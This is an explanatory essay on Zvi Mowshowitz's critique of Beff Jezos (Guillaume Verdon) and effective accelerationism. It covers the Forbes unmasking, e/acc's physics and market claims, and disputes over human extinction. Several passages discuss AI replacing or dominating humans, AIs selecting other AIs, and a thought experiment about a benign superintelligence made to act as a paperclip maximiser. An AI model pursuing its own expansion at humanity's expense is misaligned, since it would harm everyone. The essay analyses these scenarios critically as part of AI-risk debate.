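# Zvi Mowshowitz's "Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists" (December 2023)

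## Who is Beff Jezos, and why did Mowshowitz write about the account?

"Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists" is an essay by Zvi Mowshowitz about @BasedBeffJezos, an account on X (formerly Twitter) whose name is a play on Jeff Bezos. Mowshowitz, an American writer who covers AI weekly in the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, published the essay there and on the forum LessWrong in the first week of December 2023. The account's anonymous author had co-founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement whose members want to develop technology, above all AI, as fast as possible and let markets steer it. On 1 December, *Forbes* revealed that the author was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist with an AI hardware start-up.

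Verdon had accepted the exposure and people were talking about him, so Mowshowitz thought it was a good time to write what he called a reference point, in case Beff Jezos kept coming up. He said uninterested readers could skip it. He opens by rebuking Forbes and devotes most of the rest to two charges: that Verdon favours a course he himself expects would probably kill everyone, and that the e/acc label has made it nearly impossible to argue sensibly about AI.

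Mowshowitz is as keen on most new technology as any accelerationist. In the essay, he puts himself and almost everyone else who fears disaster from AI in the 99th percentile of support for nuclear power, and says much the same about most other things people could build. He makes an exception for AI because he thinks it could end the human race. The essay is gloomy partly because he agreed with the people insulting him online about nearly everything else.

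Three terms recur in the dispute. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and part of it works on risks from AI. Mowshowitz shares the concern about AI but says he has never been an effective altruist. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, which is hostile to both EA and e/acc, adds that such a machine would be "truly sentient", but the usual definitions concern ability, not consciousness. An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses the chance of a good future.

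### From a tweet to the OpenAI crisis

Beff Jezos announced a movement called effective accelerationism, a jab at effective altruism (EA), on Twitter in May 2022. He later admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. But he gave a more earnest motive in a Twitter audio discussion, preserved as diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). He said that mathematicians and physicists can reason themselves into nihilism by concluding that nothing has a point if the universe ends in heat death, and that studying the forces that produced life and intelligence had pulled him out of it. Over the following year, the movement won over some prominent people in technology, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator. Some new supporters put "e/acc" in their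 display names.

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft pressed for Altman's return, and he was back within five days. Some of the directors who had fired him had ties to EA, and many technologists concluded that fear of AI had nearly destroyed the industry's leading company. Mowshowitz saw the affair as an ordinary failure of trust. In *AI #41* he drew on the *New Yorker* reporter Charles Duhigg, who had written that Altman approached directors individually about replacing their colleague Helen Toner, and that some of them, after comparing notes, felt he had misrepresented them as supporting the move. A person familiar with Altman's side conceded that he had been "ham-fisted" but denied that he had tried to manipulate the board. Mowshowitz argued that a board has a duty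 to act if it believes its chief executive is lying to it. Both sides were still angry when Forbes published its article, less than two weeks after Altman's return.

### How Forbes identified Verdon

Verdon grew up in Montreal, studied mathematics and physics at McGill University, and did graduate work at Waterloo. He then worked at Google and its research arm X on quantum machine learning, which aims to run learning algorithms on quantum computers. He told his story later that month on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. He had begun in theoretical physics, with black holes and the early universe, and came to think that he had been studying the very large and the very small while missing the scale at which life happens, where thermodynamics matters most. He left Google, moved back in with his parents, sold his car and bought about $100,000 worth of graphics processors.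 Around the same time, he founded Extropic and wrote the e/acc manifesto with a co-founder who posts as @bayeslord and remains anonymous.

He stayed anonymous partly because secrecy was normal where he had worked and he was already hiding the company. He also found that watching his words had narrowed his thinking, and an anonymous account let him try out ideas about society that he would not have risked under his own name. Later, as the account's following grew, he took satisfaction in having built it from nothing, without relying on his credentials.

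The Forbes reporter, Emily Baker-White, matched details that Jezos had revealed about himself with public facts about Verdon. Forbes then had Catalin Grigoras, the director of the National Center for Media Forensics, compare recordings of Jezos with Verdon's talks. Verdon told Fridman that the reporters had also gone through filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission and his private Facebook account. He said that on the Thursday a first reporter was still missing some information, but then colleagues pooled their notes, and his investors began to message him that the story was coming.

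Forbes reported the result of the voice comparison as a single striking number. It was, the article stated, 2,954,870 times more likely that the speaker in one of the Jezos recordings was Verdon than that it was any other person. That wording misstates what a forensic examiner calculates. The figure is a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (probability of the observed similarity if the speaker is the same) ÷ (probability of that similarity if the speakers differ)

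Language Log's *Deep fake audio*, which deals with a different case, describes a common way to get such a ratio. Software turns the known recordings of a voice into a list of 1,024 numbers, does the same for the disputed recording, and feeds both lists to a scoring function trained on large collections of labelled speech. The function outputs the logarithm of the ratio.

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly the voices point to one speaker. It does not give the probability that Verdon was Jezos, which depends also on how plausible that was before anybody listened to a recording:

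odds after the comparison = likelihood ratio × odds before it

If the reporters had known only that Jezos was one of a million people, each equally likely, a ratio of 2,954,870 would have given odds of about three to one that he was Verdon. That is a probability of roughly 75 per cent, a poor basis for naming anyone in print. If the biographical details had already narrowed the field to ten, the same ratio would have given odds of more than 300,000 to one. Matching those details therefore mattered at least as much as the voice analysis, which is what most people remembered. The ratio's seven digits are also more exact than the method allows, because the result depends on the quality of the recordings and on the sample of other voices the examiner uses to judge how common such a resemblance is. The identification is not in doubt, since Verdon confirmed it.

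### The dispute over doxxing

Forbes said in the article that Jezos's identity was a matter of public interest because his influence was growing. It denied that it was doxxing anyone, and defined doxxing as a form of harassment, often gendered, in which someone maliciously exposes private information such as an address or phone number. Others also use the word narrowly; Fridman told Verdon he had thought it meant finding out where a person lives. But people now more often use it in a wider sense that covers what Forbes did, which was to publish the real identity of someone who writes under a pseudonym, without his consent.

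The choice of word doesn't settle whether the unmasking was justified, because a newspaper can have good reason to unmask someone. Verdon had just passed 50,000 followers, and he asked where the threshold was supposed to be. His follower count alone is a weak reason. The case is stronger given who the followers were, and stronger still because he was campaigning anonymously for building AI as fast as possible while founding a company to sell hardware for it. Readers could reasonably want to know that, and only the unmasking revealed it. Verdon's argument for pseudonyms counts against the unmasking. His account criticised the leading AI companies and accused them of favouring safety rules that would shut out competitors. He said that once those companies knew who he was, they would know where to apply pressure.

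Mowshowitz flatly opposed doxxing people, even people whose policies you think are likely to kill you and everyone you love. He saw nothing wrong with writing under "a pseudonym with a cumulative reputation", meaning a lasting name that readers can judge by its record, rather than a throwaway one. He added that anyone who does doxx people should at least admit it, a dig at the Forbes definition.

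The blogger Scott Alexander, who took down his blog Slate Star Codex in 2020 because *The New York Times* was going to print his full name, went further. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 305*, he said that he disagreed with Jezos on the issues, but that he had blocked Baker-White on X, would avoid linking to Forbes for at least a year and would never give an interview to one of its journalists. He thought this case was worse than his own, because people had excused his exposure by saying that he had revealed his name elsewhere and so was "asking for it", whereas Forbes had identified Jezos with voice recognition software. But the trail to Jezos also began with things he had disclosed about himself, so the two cases differ less than Alexander suggested.

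Mike Solana, who edits the technology publication Pirate Wires, was the angriest. In *Thot Police*, he accused Baker-White of hinting, without a single post to support it, that Verdon was close to white supremacy. He saw the hint in her mention of Nick Land, a philosopher of accelerationism whom many have disowned for his racism. Solana argued that the article's true targets were Andreessen and Tan, and that it was a warning to every anonymous poster who might side with them. He thought the argument over the meaning of "dox" distracted from the only question that mattered, whether people have a right to speak in public without giving their names. He also faulted Verdon for answering Forbes, writing that if Verdon had refused, the magazine would have had only an unverified name and a few unimpressed professors.

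At least two journalists defended Forbes, although Mowshowitz remarked that he had yet to see anyone at all do so. That may well be true of what he had read, since most of the response was critical. Deana also noted the backlash in *Malware*, a newsletter with no stake in the fight. But Solana, Forbes's fiercest critic, reported that Alex Konrad, a Forbes journalist who had contributed to the article, defended it on X. Solana also mentioned another journalist, whose name he gave as William Tuton, who had argued in a post, later shared by Baker-White, that Verdon was a willing party to his own unmasking.

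Verdon gave Forbes an interview, but it is hard to call that consent to being named, because the reporters already had his name and had contacted his investors. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that "they had me cornered", and he felt he owed it to the company to get ahead of the story.

### What Verdon did next

Once he was cornered, Verdon posted that he was Beff Jezos, described his career at Google, and introduced Extropic to the public as the maker of a new kind of computer for AI. He added that the ideas behind the machine had influenced the first e/acc texts. Mowshowitz, though no admirer, called this the right strategic play. A week after the article, Verdon told the "inside story" on Upstream's podcast episode *Beff Jezos on doxxing, e/acc, and why crypto will save AI* (2023), and by the end of the month Fortune (2023) was treating Verdon and Beff Jezos as the same person.

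Extropic builds circuits that use the natural noise in transistors as a source of randomness. An ordinary chip spends energy overcoming that noise to force each transistor to be definitely on or off. Many AI methods need random samples, and Extropic expects to save a great deal of power by getting them directly from the noise. According to Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026), by the summer of 2026 the company had built a test chip, shipped dozens of desktop systems based on it to early users, and sent the design of a much larger chip, the Z1, to be manufactured, with early access planned for 2027. In July, Extropic (2026) also announced a non-binding letter of intent from the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million. The claims of energy savings, which run as high as ten-thousandfold over graphics processors for suitable tasks, are still the company's own.

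## What does e/acc claim, and do its arguments from physics and markets hold?

In July 2022, two months after the movement's announcement, Verdon and @bayeslord explained its reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a quickly assembled list of points on the newsletter platform Substack. The argument runs from molecules to economic policy in about seven steps:

1. Matter that takes in energy tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, energy spread too thinly to use). Physicists call this dissipative adaptation. Because of it, the universe "exponentially favors" futures full of such matter.
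2. Life is one result. Many copies of an organism use up free energy faster than one does, so evolution is a special case of the same tendency.
3. Intelligence speeds up the adaptation by letting organisms spot useful patterns in their surroundings. Consciousness appears once intelligence passes some threshold.
4. Agents combine into "meta-organisms", such as firms and states, which compete for resources.
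5. Under capitalism, resources flow to the meta-organisms that are most useful to civilisation, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
6. Central control fails because nobody can model a society well enough to steer it. It also suppresses the variety that adaptation needs.
7. People should therefore help the process towards its limit, the "technocapital singularity".

E/acc's argument moves from physics to economics, and then from what happens to what people ought to do. Verdon and @bayeslord also say they have no loyalty to biological bodies, which became Mowshowitz's main complaint.

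### What e/acc took from Nick Land

A footnote in the "Notes" credits Nick Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. The idea of the singularity also comes from Land. According to a news article that Low (2023) reposted, he wrote years earlier that capitalism and AI would collide in a "techno-capital singularity", after which people could no longer contain technology. Verdon and @bayeslord made this loss of control a goal to reach quickly.

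E/acc differs from other forms of accelerationism in its view of capitalism. The critic Benjamin Noys, who coined the term "accelerationism", defines it as a movement that embraces technology in order to "punch through to a postcapitalist future". In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) finds that few people still fit that description. E/acc's supporters see capitalism as the driver of acceleration and don't plan to replace it. The main novelty of e/acc is its use of physics, which makes Land's picture of capitalism look like a natural law.

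### Does the universe favour whatever dissipates most?

The physics comes from Jeremy England, who was an assistant professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he proposed that life follows from thermodynamics. Its origin and evolution, in a phrase that Scientific American quoted, "should be as unsurprising as rocks rolling downhill". He built on a relation that Gavin Crooks published in 1999. Imagine filming some small process and playing the film backwards. Crooks worked out how the chances of the two compare:

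chance of the process ÷ chance of its exact reverse = e^σ

Here σ is the heat that the process releases into its surroundings, in units of kT, which is roughly the energy of one random thermal kick at temperature T. A process that releases 1 unit is about 2.7 times as likely as its reverse, and one that releases 10 units is about 22,000 times as likely. A billiard ball warms the cloth as it slows down. The cloth could in principle return that heat to the ball in one coordinated push, but this is so unlikely that nobody will ever see it.

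That is where the word "exponentially" in the "Notes" comes from. But Crooks compared a process with its own reverse, while Verdon and @bayeslord compare two different futures. Two invented processes that start from the same state show why the difference matters.

| Process | Heat dissipated (kT) | Forward rate per second | Reverse rate per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.001 | 0.000000045 |
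| B | 5 | 1 | 0.0067 |

A and B both obey the relation, since each forward rate is e^σ times its reverse. B happens a thousand times as often as A, even though A dissipates twice as much heat each time. The relation fixes only the ratio between a forward rate and its reverse. The rates themselves depend on barriers, such as the energy needed to break a chemical bond.

A defender of the "Notes" could answer that the result changes over a longer time. The system returns from B's outcome after about two and a half minutes but stays in A's for more than eight months. If there are no other routes, it will probably be in A's outcome after a few days. This is close to the intuition behind England's hypothesis. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, explains that energy a system has absorbed and then dissipated is no longer available to drive it back.

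But waiting longer does not always solve the problem when something keeps driving the system in circles, as sunlight and food do with living things. *Non-dissipative effects in nonequilibrium systems* (2016) gives a simple example, a loop of three states in which every clockwise step dissipates the same amount. With no driving, the system spends a third of its time in each state. If each clockwise step dissipates 2 units and the link between states 1 and 2 is ten times slower than the other links, the system spends about 73 per cent of its time in state 1, because the step to state 2 is slow. Dissipation cannot explain the difference, because it is the same for every clockwise step.

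England knew that speed matters. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, derived an expression for how likely a driven system is to reach one outcome and not another. In words:

log of (chance of outcome 1 ÷ chance of outcome 2) = size + access + average dissipation − unevenness

Each term is a difference between the two outcomes. The size term favors the outcome with more microscopic arrangements of the same matter. The access term favors the outcome from which the system could more easily return, since low barriers speed up travel in both directions. An outcome also gains if the system dissipates a lot of heat on the way there, and loses if the amount varies greatly from one attempt to the next. In the example above, A gains 5 from its extra dissipation but loses about 12 on access, and the net loss of about 7 makes it a thousand times less likely than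 B over a short period.

Perunov and colleagues argue that a large collection of particles has so many possible arrangements that a great many will be equally large and equally accessible. Among those, the likely outcomes should be the ones that formed through reliably high dissipation. This serious hypothesis doesn't require anything in the system to reproduce. But they say explicitly that maximising average dissipation alone does not identify a likely outcome. Verdon and @bayeslord use the claim about dissipation without these qualifications.

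The hypothesis also concerns how a structure formed, which need not predict what it does afterwards. Perunov and colleagues mention a simulated chemical mixture that came to resonate with the frequency driving it, and in 2017 Quanta Magazine's *First Support for a Physics Theory of Life* described the first tests as encouraging. But Marsh describes another simulation, by England and two colleagues, in which the mixture absorbed a lot of work along the way and ended in states that were worse at absorbing it. This is the opposite of the steadily growing energy consumption described in the "Notes".

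Even in living things, more dissipation often brings no improvement. In *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, Baiesi and Maes (2017) modelled kinesin, a protein that carries cargo around cells. When they raised the concentration of its fuel from 1 to 10 millimolar, its efficiency peaked at about 3.5 millimolar and then fell, while dissipation kept rising. In *Kinetic asymmetry versus dissipation in the evolution of chemical systems*, Mandal, Sen and Astumian (2022) studied enzymes that drift along a chemical gradient. The enzymes must dissipate energy to drift, but the direction depends on reaction and diffusion rates. They conclude that systems move towards the states that are hardest to leave, whether or not those states dissipate the most.

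Dissipation and selection do go together in some settings. *Dissipation-driven selection of states in non-equilibrium chemical networks* describes model reactions in a temperature gradient where the two rise together, though reaction rates are in control there too. *A Formal Physical Framework for the Origin of Life* (2026) presents Darwinian evolution as overwhelmingly probable once certain thresholds have been passed. It also proposes feeding a reactor the building blocks of RNA to test whether the logarithm of its heat output curves upwards when evolving molecules take over. A positive result would be important for understanding the origin of life, but would provide very little evidence about venture capital.

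The LessWrong post *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* accepts England's derivation but argues that the theory can predict hardly anything about a planet or a civilisation. Sunlight ends up as heat whether it falls on a tree or on bare soil. Mercury is small but close to the Sun, so it receives roughly as much solar energy in total as the Earth does, yet it is lifeless. A dark forest does absorb more light than pale sand, so life can change the total slightly, but not by enough to explain why there is a forest. To find out whether life will arise somewhere, you still have to study the chemistry, which the general principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

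The critic adds that England's equation applies to systems driven from outside, and as far as anyone knows, nothing drives the universe as a whole. If entropy were the goal, life would be a poor way to pursue it, because throwing nutrients into any realistic black hole creates more entropy than feeding them to bacteria, however many generations the bacteria breed. England was more careful than many of his admirers. A comment under *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* quotes him writing in 2015 that his hypothesis should seem "too simple an idea to be true".

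### Fisher's theorem and the value of variety

Verdon and @bayeslord rely on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher to extend their argument from organisms to markets. In the theorem's simplest form, selection raises a population's average fitness in proportion to the variance in fitness, which measures how widely its members differ. If half a population has fitness 1.0 and half has 1.2, the mean is 1.1 and the variance is 0.01. The fitter half leaves more offspring and grows to about 55 per cent of the population in one generation, which raises the mean by 0.01 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.009. If everyone had the same fitness, selection would not raise the mean.

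The theorem supports the modest claim that a society which forbids all experiments will stop improving, but it does not show that more variety is always better. If a type at 0.8 replaces the 1.0 type, the variance rises to 0.04. The mean then rises by 0.04 a generation, more than four times as fast as before, but this only takes it from 1.0 to 1.04, which is still below where the first population started. The new population can catch up later, provided that no bad variant does damage that outlasts the variant itself. People who fear AI think that one failed experiment could do such damage.

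Fitness here means success in reproducing, not welfare, so even a parasite can have plenty of it. Likewise, if profit lets a firm survive and spread, then competition selects for profit, whether the firm earned it by making a better product or by dumping its waste in a river. Saying that resources flow to the firms with the most "utility" for civilisation assumes, without proof, that the firms that win this competition are the most useful ones.

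The argument for variety also conflicts with e/acc's own politics. In another footnote, the "Notes" suggest an archipelago of small states with different rules, competing for members and capital. A world in which some countries restrict AI and others don't has more variety than one in which none may.

### If the universe favours something, should we help?

Verdon and @bayeslord conclude that people should follow "the will of the universe". Even if the physics were right and the universe did favour civilisations that capture ever more energy, this conclusion would mistakenly derive what ought to be from what is. A reader who commented under the "Notes" imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the nutrients in her body will feed younger living things. The doctor may be right about the nutrients, but that doesn't justify refusing to treat her.

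Others have used thermodynamics to argue for thrift. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) recounts that the Nobel-winning chemist Wilhelm Ostwald proposed a "thermodynamic imperative" in 1912: "Waste not free energy; treasure it and make the best use of it." The "Notes" instead describe consuming free energy faster as "more optimal", and the laws of physics don't show which view to follow.

The "Notes" are also unclear about what there should be more of. In *what are some good critiques of e acc*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant says that Verdon and his circle in effect worship entropy. That is a little unfair, because the "Notes" call for turning free energy into "utility" and for spreading intelligence. But the physics, at best, concerns entropy. A forest fire and a hospital both produce entropy, so preferring the hospital requires an idea of what is good that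 doesn't come from thermodynamics.

Supporters can reply that resistance is futile. According to the "Notes", a society that tries to stand still eventually loses to one that adapts. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) repeats the argument, calling growth one of the "physical imperatives of the universe" and therefore answering "an unequivocal no" to whether it should halt. The LessWrong critic replies that somebody thrown out of an aeroplane does not get to choose whether to obey gravity. If the outcome were as certain as falling, it would not need a movement to promote it, and if the movement can affect the outcome, its opponents can too.

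A weaker version of the reply, that a country that slows down alone may hand the lead to its rivals, is more plausible. This is a real difficulty for anyone who wants to restrain AI, but it comes from competition, which, unlike a law of physics, treaties and export controls can sometimes change.

In *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, Mowshowitz attacks e/acc's goal and hardly examines its physics, which he mentions only in a jibe about a "thermodynamic God". He writes that the future Verdon wants "would not provide anything that I value". That objection would stand even if Verdon's physics were correct, so the physics is largely irrelevant to their disagreement. But the objection does not answer the case for markets, which is the best part of the "Notes".

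### The case for markets without the physics

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic version of this case in the 1940s. The knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, and much of it is local, short-lived or hard to put into words. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without knowing why. No planning office could collect all that knowledge in time to tell manufacturers to make the same changes.

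Verdon and @bayeslord also argue that regulators work with crude models of a chaotic society they can only partly observe. Total surveillance would not solve this, they say, because officials would still have to simplify the data until a human could understand it. They add that information degrades as it passes up a hierarchy, and that if the people at the top are corrupt or mistaken, no one below can correct them. This last point is particularly strong for AI. A single authority with power over the most capable systems would be tempting to capture, and everyone would suffer from its errors.

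All of this rests on ordinary facts about knowledge and incentives. It doesn't depend on the Crooks relation, on dissipative adaptation, or on whether capitalism is an intelligence. Mowshowitz, who favours building almost everything except dangerously capable AI, accepts much of it.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) finds e/acc's "blind faith in markets" more worrying than its faith in technology, and objects to managing a 21st-century technology with an 18th-century economic system. The system's age is a weak objection. A more serious one is that prices reflect only the costs that somebody has to pay. Suppose a company expects to earn $10 billion by releasing an AI system that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, ten times the gain. But a company worth $1 trillion can lose at most that much,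 so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. It will release the system, and its competitors have the same incentive.

The claim that nobody can control a chaotic system is also too strong. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without modeling how the air moves. Rules can work similarly. Making a developer liable for damage, or requiring it to carry insurance, changes only what it has to pay for and leaves the technical decisions to people who know the details. Hayek's argument is strong against a ministry that tries to direct AI research, but much weaker against rules like these. It also gives no reason to prefer the fastest possible pace. If investors and insurers had to bear that $100 billion themselves, they would ask for a delay.

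## Does Verdon accept a future without humans, as Mowshowitz says?

Mowshowitz put his main charge in a heading, "Beff Jezos Advocates Actions He Thinks Would Probably Kill Everyone", and added that Verdon is openly fine with this and believes it would be good. Later in the essay he wrote, more mildly, that Verdon thinks growth must come at the expense of nearly everything else, including "the risk of human extinction". Accepting some risk of disaster, as many people do, is different from supporting a plan because you expect it to kill everyone and approve of that, which hardly anyone does.

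Mowshowitz's charge combines three beliefs that a person could hold separately: that a mind matters equally whether it runs on neurons or silicon, that human extinction would be acceptable if something worthy replaced us, and that building AI as fast as possible will probably kill everyone. Verdon clearly holds the first belief and comes close to holding the second, at least if extinction happens gradually. But he has argued at length against the third, and Mowshowitz's heading is wrong unless Verdon believes it.

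### What Verdon means by post-humanism

In the "Notes", Verdon and @bayeslord say that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and Verdon calls himself a post-humanist. They argue that consciousness and intelligence will have to move into non-biological bodies to spread to the stars. They predict that people who insist on the human form will one day seem like those who put the Earth at the centre of the universe.

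None of this means Verdon wants anybody dead. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that some of the hostility could come from terminology. The commenter would be happy to live as an upload, a copy of a person's mind running on a computer. Verdon would call that post-human, while others would call it transhuman, the usual word for people who have improved themselves with technology. In 2026 Verdon said on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, that he would "absolutely" upload himself. Another commenter relayed a friend's view that utilitarians in effective altruism have to agree with Verdon, since they want to maximise well-being wherever it occurs and can't give humans a special status.

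One passage in the "Notes" goes further. Verdon and @bayeslord write that human intelligence would never have emerged if every species had been scared of "evolutionary forks from itself". That is true, but the species that humans forked from are all gone. They don't say that humans should expect the same fate, though the comparison obviously suggests it. The passage is some evidence that Verdon accepts human extinction, but not that he expects AI to kill people.

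Mowshowitz also relied on Verdon's posts on X. A reader thought one of these posts implied "some trans-humanist position, not necessarily extinction".

### Do the two sides agree about what would happen?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for about two decades that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, wasn't sure what he and Verdon would debate. As far as he could tell, they agreed about which actions would lead to which outcomes and disagreed only about whether the result was terrible or good. Mowshowitz understood Verdon the same way.

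Yudkowsky wrote out what an opponent would have to say for the dispute to be about facts. The opponent would have to predict that AIs built on "almost any set of design principles" will care about other conscious minds for their own sake. These AIs would also look on the universe with wonder, forbid slavery, and raise all the humans who ask for it, and only them, to their own level. The opponent would have to call this a truth that anyone can check, and promise to back down if it proved false.

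The promise to back down is fair to ask for, because it separates people who think AI will be kind from people who don't care whether it is. The rest of the statement is too demanding, because an AI could leave people alive without feeling wonder. It might go on doing what its customers pay for, which is roughly what Verdon predicts. So he and Yudkowsky do disagree about facts.

One LessWrong reader was willing to sign most of Yudkowsky's statement but rejected the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind of any level of intelligence can have almost any goal. Another commenter replied with a thought experiment. Suppose every superintelligence is kind, and someone puts one in a simulation. At each moment, they ask it to predict what a hypothetical machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would do next. A real machine carries out the prediction, and they wipe the kind mind's memory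 before asking again. The system behaves exactly like a superintelligent paperclip-maker, although the only mind inside it is kind. The example shows that intelligence can't guarantee good behaviour, but it leaves open the question Verdon and Yudkowsky disagree about, which is whether developers are likely to build something dangerous by accident.

### The defence: alignment by default

Several LessWrong commenters thought Mowshowitz had got Verdon wrong. One complained that he spent too much time on what Yudkowsky thinks Verdon thinks. The commenters quoted the "Notes" to show that Verdon values consciousness, expects unconscious "zombie" intelligences to lose out to conscious ones, and trusts markets to keep AI benign, since killing humanity would be an enormous economic loss. One of them summed this up as "alignment by default", the belief that advanced AI will share or respect human values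 without special effort.

This is much closer to what Verdon expects than Mowshowitz's account is. On the Lex Fridman Podcast that December, Fridman asked whether he worried that AI would replace humans. Verdon said that humans would most likely augment themselves with AI, and that purely artificial minds would exist alongside them. "We may dilute ourselves", he conceded. He also said that we owe it to future humans to build AI, because a bigger civilisation could support more of them. Fridman read out goals from another e/acc post, including policies to make the human population grow. People who expected everyone to die would be unlikely to have that goal.

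Fridman then asked Verdon for his p(doom), the probability that AI eventually kills all or most people. Verdon refused to give one, saying that the world is too chaotic for such estimates and that evolution has biased us towards imagining frightening futures. But he also said that a small group using AI to rule everyone else was much more likely than the "Sci-Fi" scenarios, so he did have a rough estimate of doom, and it was low. If the future is too chaotic to predict extinction, it is also too chaotic to support his prediction that people and machines will merge and prosper.

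Even Liron Shapira, a determined opponent of e/acc, describes its forecast as optimistic. Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and thinks catastrophe is very likely, debated Verdon and other supporters in an audio discussion on X. He thinks they are badly mistaken, but in his summary, they think superintelligence is unlikely to doom humanity because that would be an exception to the rule that new technology is always worth accelerating.

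### Would zombies lose?

The commenters' defence shows that Verdon has an optimistic forecast, but not that the forecast is sound. The forecast's weakest part is the claim about zombies. The "Notes" state that zombies will be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage". One LessWrong reader answered "Citation needed", but had seen no good evidence for the opposite view either. To test the claim, you would have to compare the energy use of two systems with the same abilities, one conscious and one not, and nobody knows how to tell which is which.

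The best argument in its favour came from a commenter who said that humans are conscious because consciousness was the shortest route, at least for evolution, to our abilities. That may be true, but evolution could only modify the animals it already had. Engineers can start from other designs, as they did with aeroplanes, which fly without feathers. The commenter also doubted that happiness gives much of an advantage, so the winners could be conscious and miserable.

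A technology that wastes energy can still spread. Verdon told Manifold that a brain runs on 20 watts, and guessed that Anthropic's Mythos model might need a megawatt. If he's right, the machine uses 50,000 times as much power as the brain, yet companies are building as many of them as they can. Even if zombies were somewhat less efficient than conscious AIs, people could still build them in vast numbers.

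This matters because the defence depends on Verdon's concern for consciousness. Another reader thought the first AGI probably wouldn't be conscious, so anyone who wants to preserve "the light of consciousness" has a reason not to hurry. If the zombie claim is wrong, e/acc could end consciousness instead of spreading it.

Even if the claim were true, it wouldn't mean humans were safe. The friend whose opinion one commenter posted said that Verdon doesn't expect AI to kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness would be worse. But a worse world could still come about. And if total consciousness is what counts, replacing eight billion people with a trillion conscious machines would be a large improvement. The friend accepted part of this, saying that if people stopped having enough children, or an asteroid killed everyone, it would be good from an e/acc point of view for AI to survive,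 since some highly conscious life is better than none. Most people who fear AI could agree with that, but they object to building an AI that could itself kill everyone.

### Will the market keep people safe?

Verdon puts more weight on markets. Fridman described an argument by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, that AI development is an evolutionary process and that natural selection will favour AIs over humans. Verdon agreed that the process is evolutionary but not that it will favour AIs over humans. He said people run the AI systems that are useful to them and drop the rest, much as they turned wolves into dogs. He also thinks that whoever deploys an AI should be liable for what it does, so that customers will refuse to buy unreliable products.

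This mechanism is real and helps explain why companies try to make chatbots helpful and polite. But people could breed dogs because they were smarter than wolves and decided which ones had puppies, and they selected for traits they could see. A customer can drop an AI that gives bad answers, but not one whose fault appears only after it has gained great power. Verdon also expects many future workers to be AIs. If AIs also do much of the buying, they will do much of the selecting, and his argument includes no reason to expect them to select for usefulness to humans.

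Extinction would certainly be bad for business, but a company may risk it anyway if its losses are capped. Verdon's trust in markets is good evidence that he doesn't expect a catastrophe, but it gives other people little reason to agree with him.

### What the followers believe

Mowshowitz did not accuse the whole movement of holding the position he attributed to Verdon. He wrote that surveys showed "perhaps roughly 15%" of people with e/acc in their Twitter profiles endorsing it, and that most of the others wanted people to survive but hadn't thought such scenarios through.

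A figure like this shows that some respondents say they hold the view and most don't. It can't show how common the view is among supporters, because those who answer a survey may differ from those who don't. Some respondents may also have been joking. Verdon told the Lex Fridman Podcast that part of the fun of e/acc was "meta-irony", where outsiders can't tell whether its members are serious. Followers' beliefs also don't show what Verdon himself thinks.

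### The debate with Connor Leahy

A debate could have cleared this up, but Verdon backed out of one with Hendrycks. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose show Verdon had been keen to join, offered another. Verdon refused and accused Patel of wanting to promote worthless cryptocurrencies. To ease any worry about unfair treatment, Patel then offered to stream the debate live without a moderator, but Verdon declined that too. Shapira says Verdon was "too chicken" to debate him except in their discussion on X.

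Verdon did agree to debate Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture. When Mowshowitz's essay came out, a prediction market gave the debate an 83 per cent chance of happening. It was released on 3 February 2024 as Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024) and lasted about three hours. Verdon argued for growth and adaptability and against over-regulation and centralised control. Leahy spent much of the time trying to find out what limits Verdon would accept. They discussed leaded petrol, hostile aliens, and whether it would be all right to publish the blueprints of an F-16 fighter jet.

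The exchange most relevant to extinction was about physics. According to *my thoughts on the beff jezos connor leahy debate*, a LessWrong post by a viewer who disliked Leahy's approach, Verdon said that e/acc was about maximising free energy, not entropy. Leahy asked whether e/acc should then want to collapse the false vacuum. Physicists think empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If a small region dropped to a lower one, the change would spread at almost the speed of light, releasing energy and destroying everything it reached.

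The viewer called this question "bad faith". Another reader agreed that Leahy had debated very poorly but thought this question was fair, because Verdon so often says that physics supports his values. That seems right, since a goal that comes straight from physics ought to apply in extreme cases too. Verdon can reply that he wants energy to sustain a civilisation, and a collapsing vacuum would leave no civilisation to sustain. But then he has chosen to value civilisation, and could choose to value people as well.

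According to Mowshowitz, who took detailed notes on the debate, Verdon briefly but clearly accepted that free energy and growth were not his only ultimate values. This weakens the case against him, because if he values other things for their own sake, nobody can infer his attitude to human extinction from his slogans about thermodynamics.

### Mowshowitz's three Jezoses

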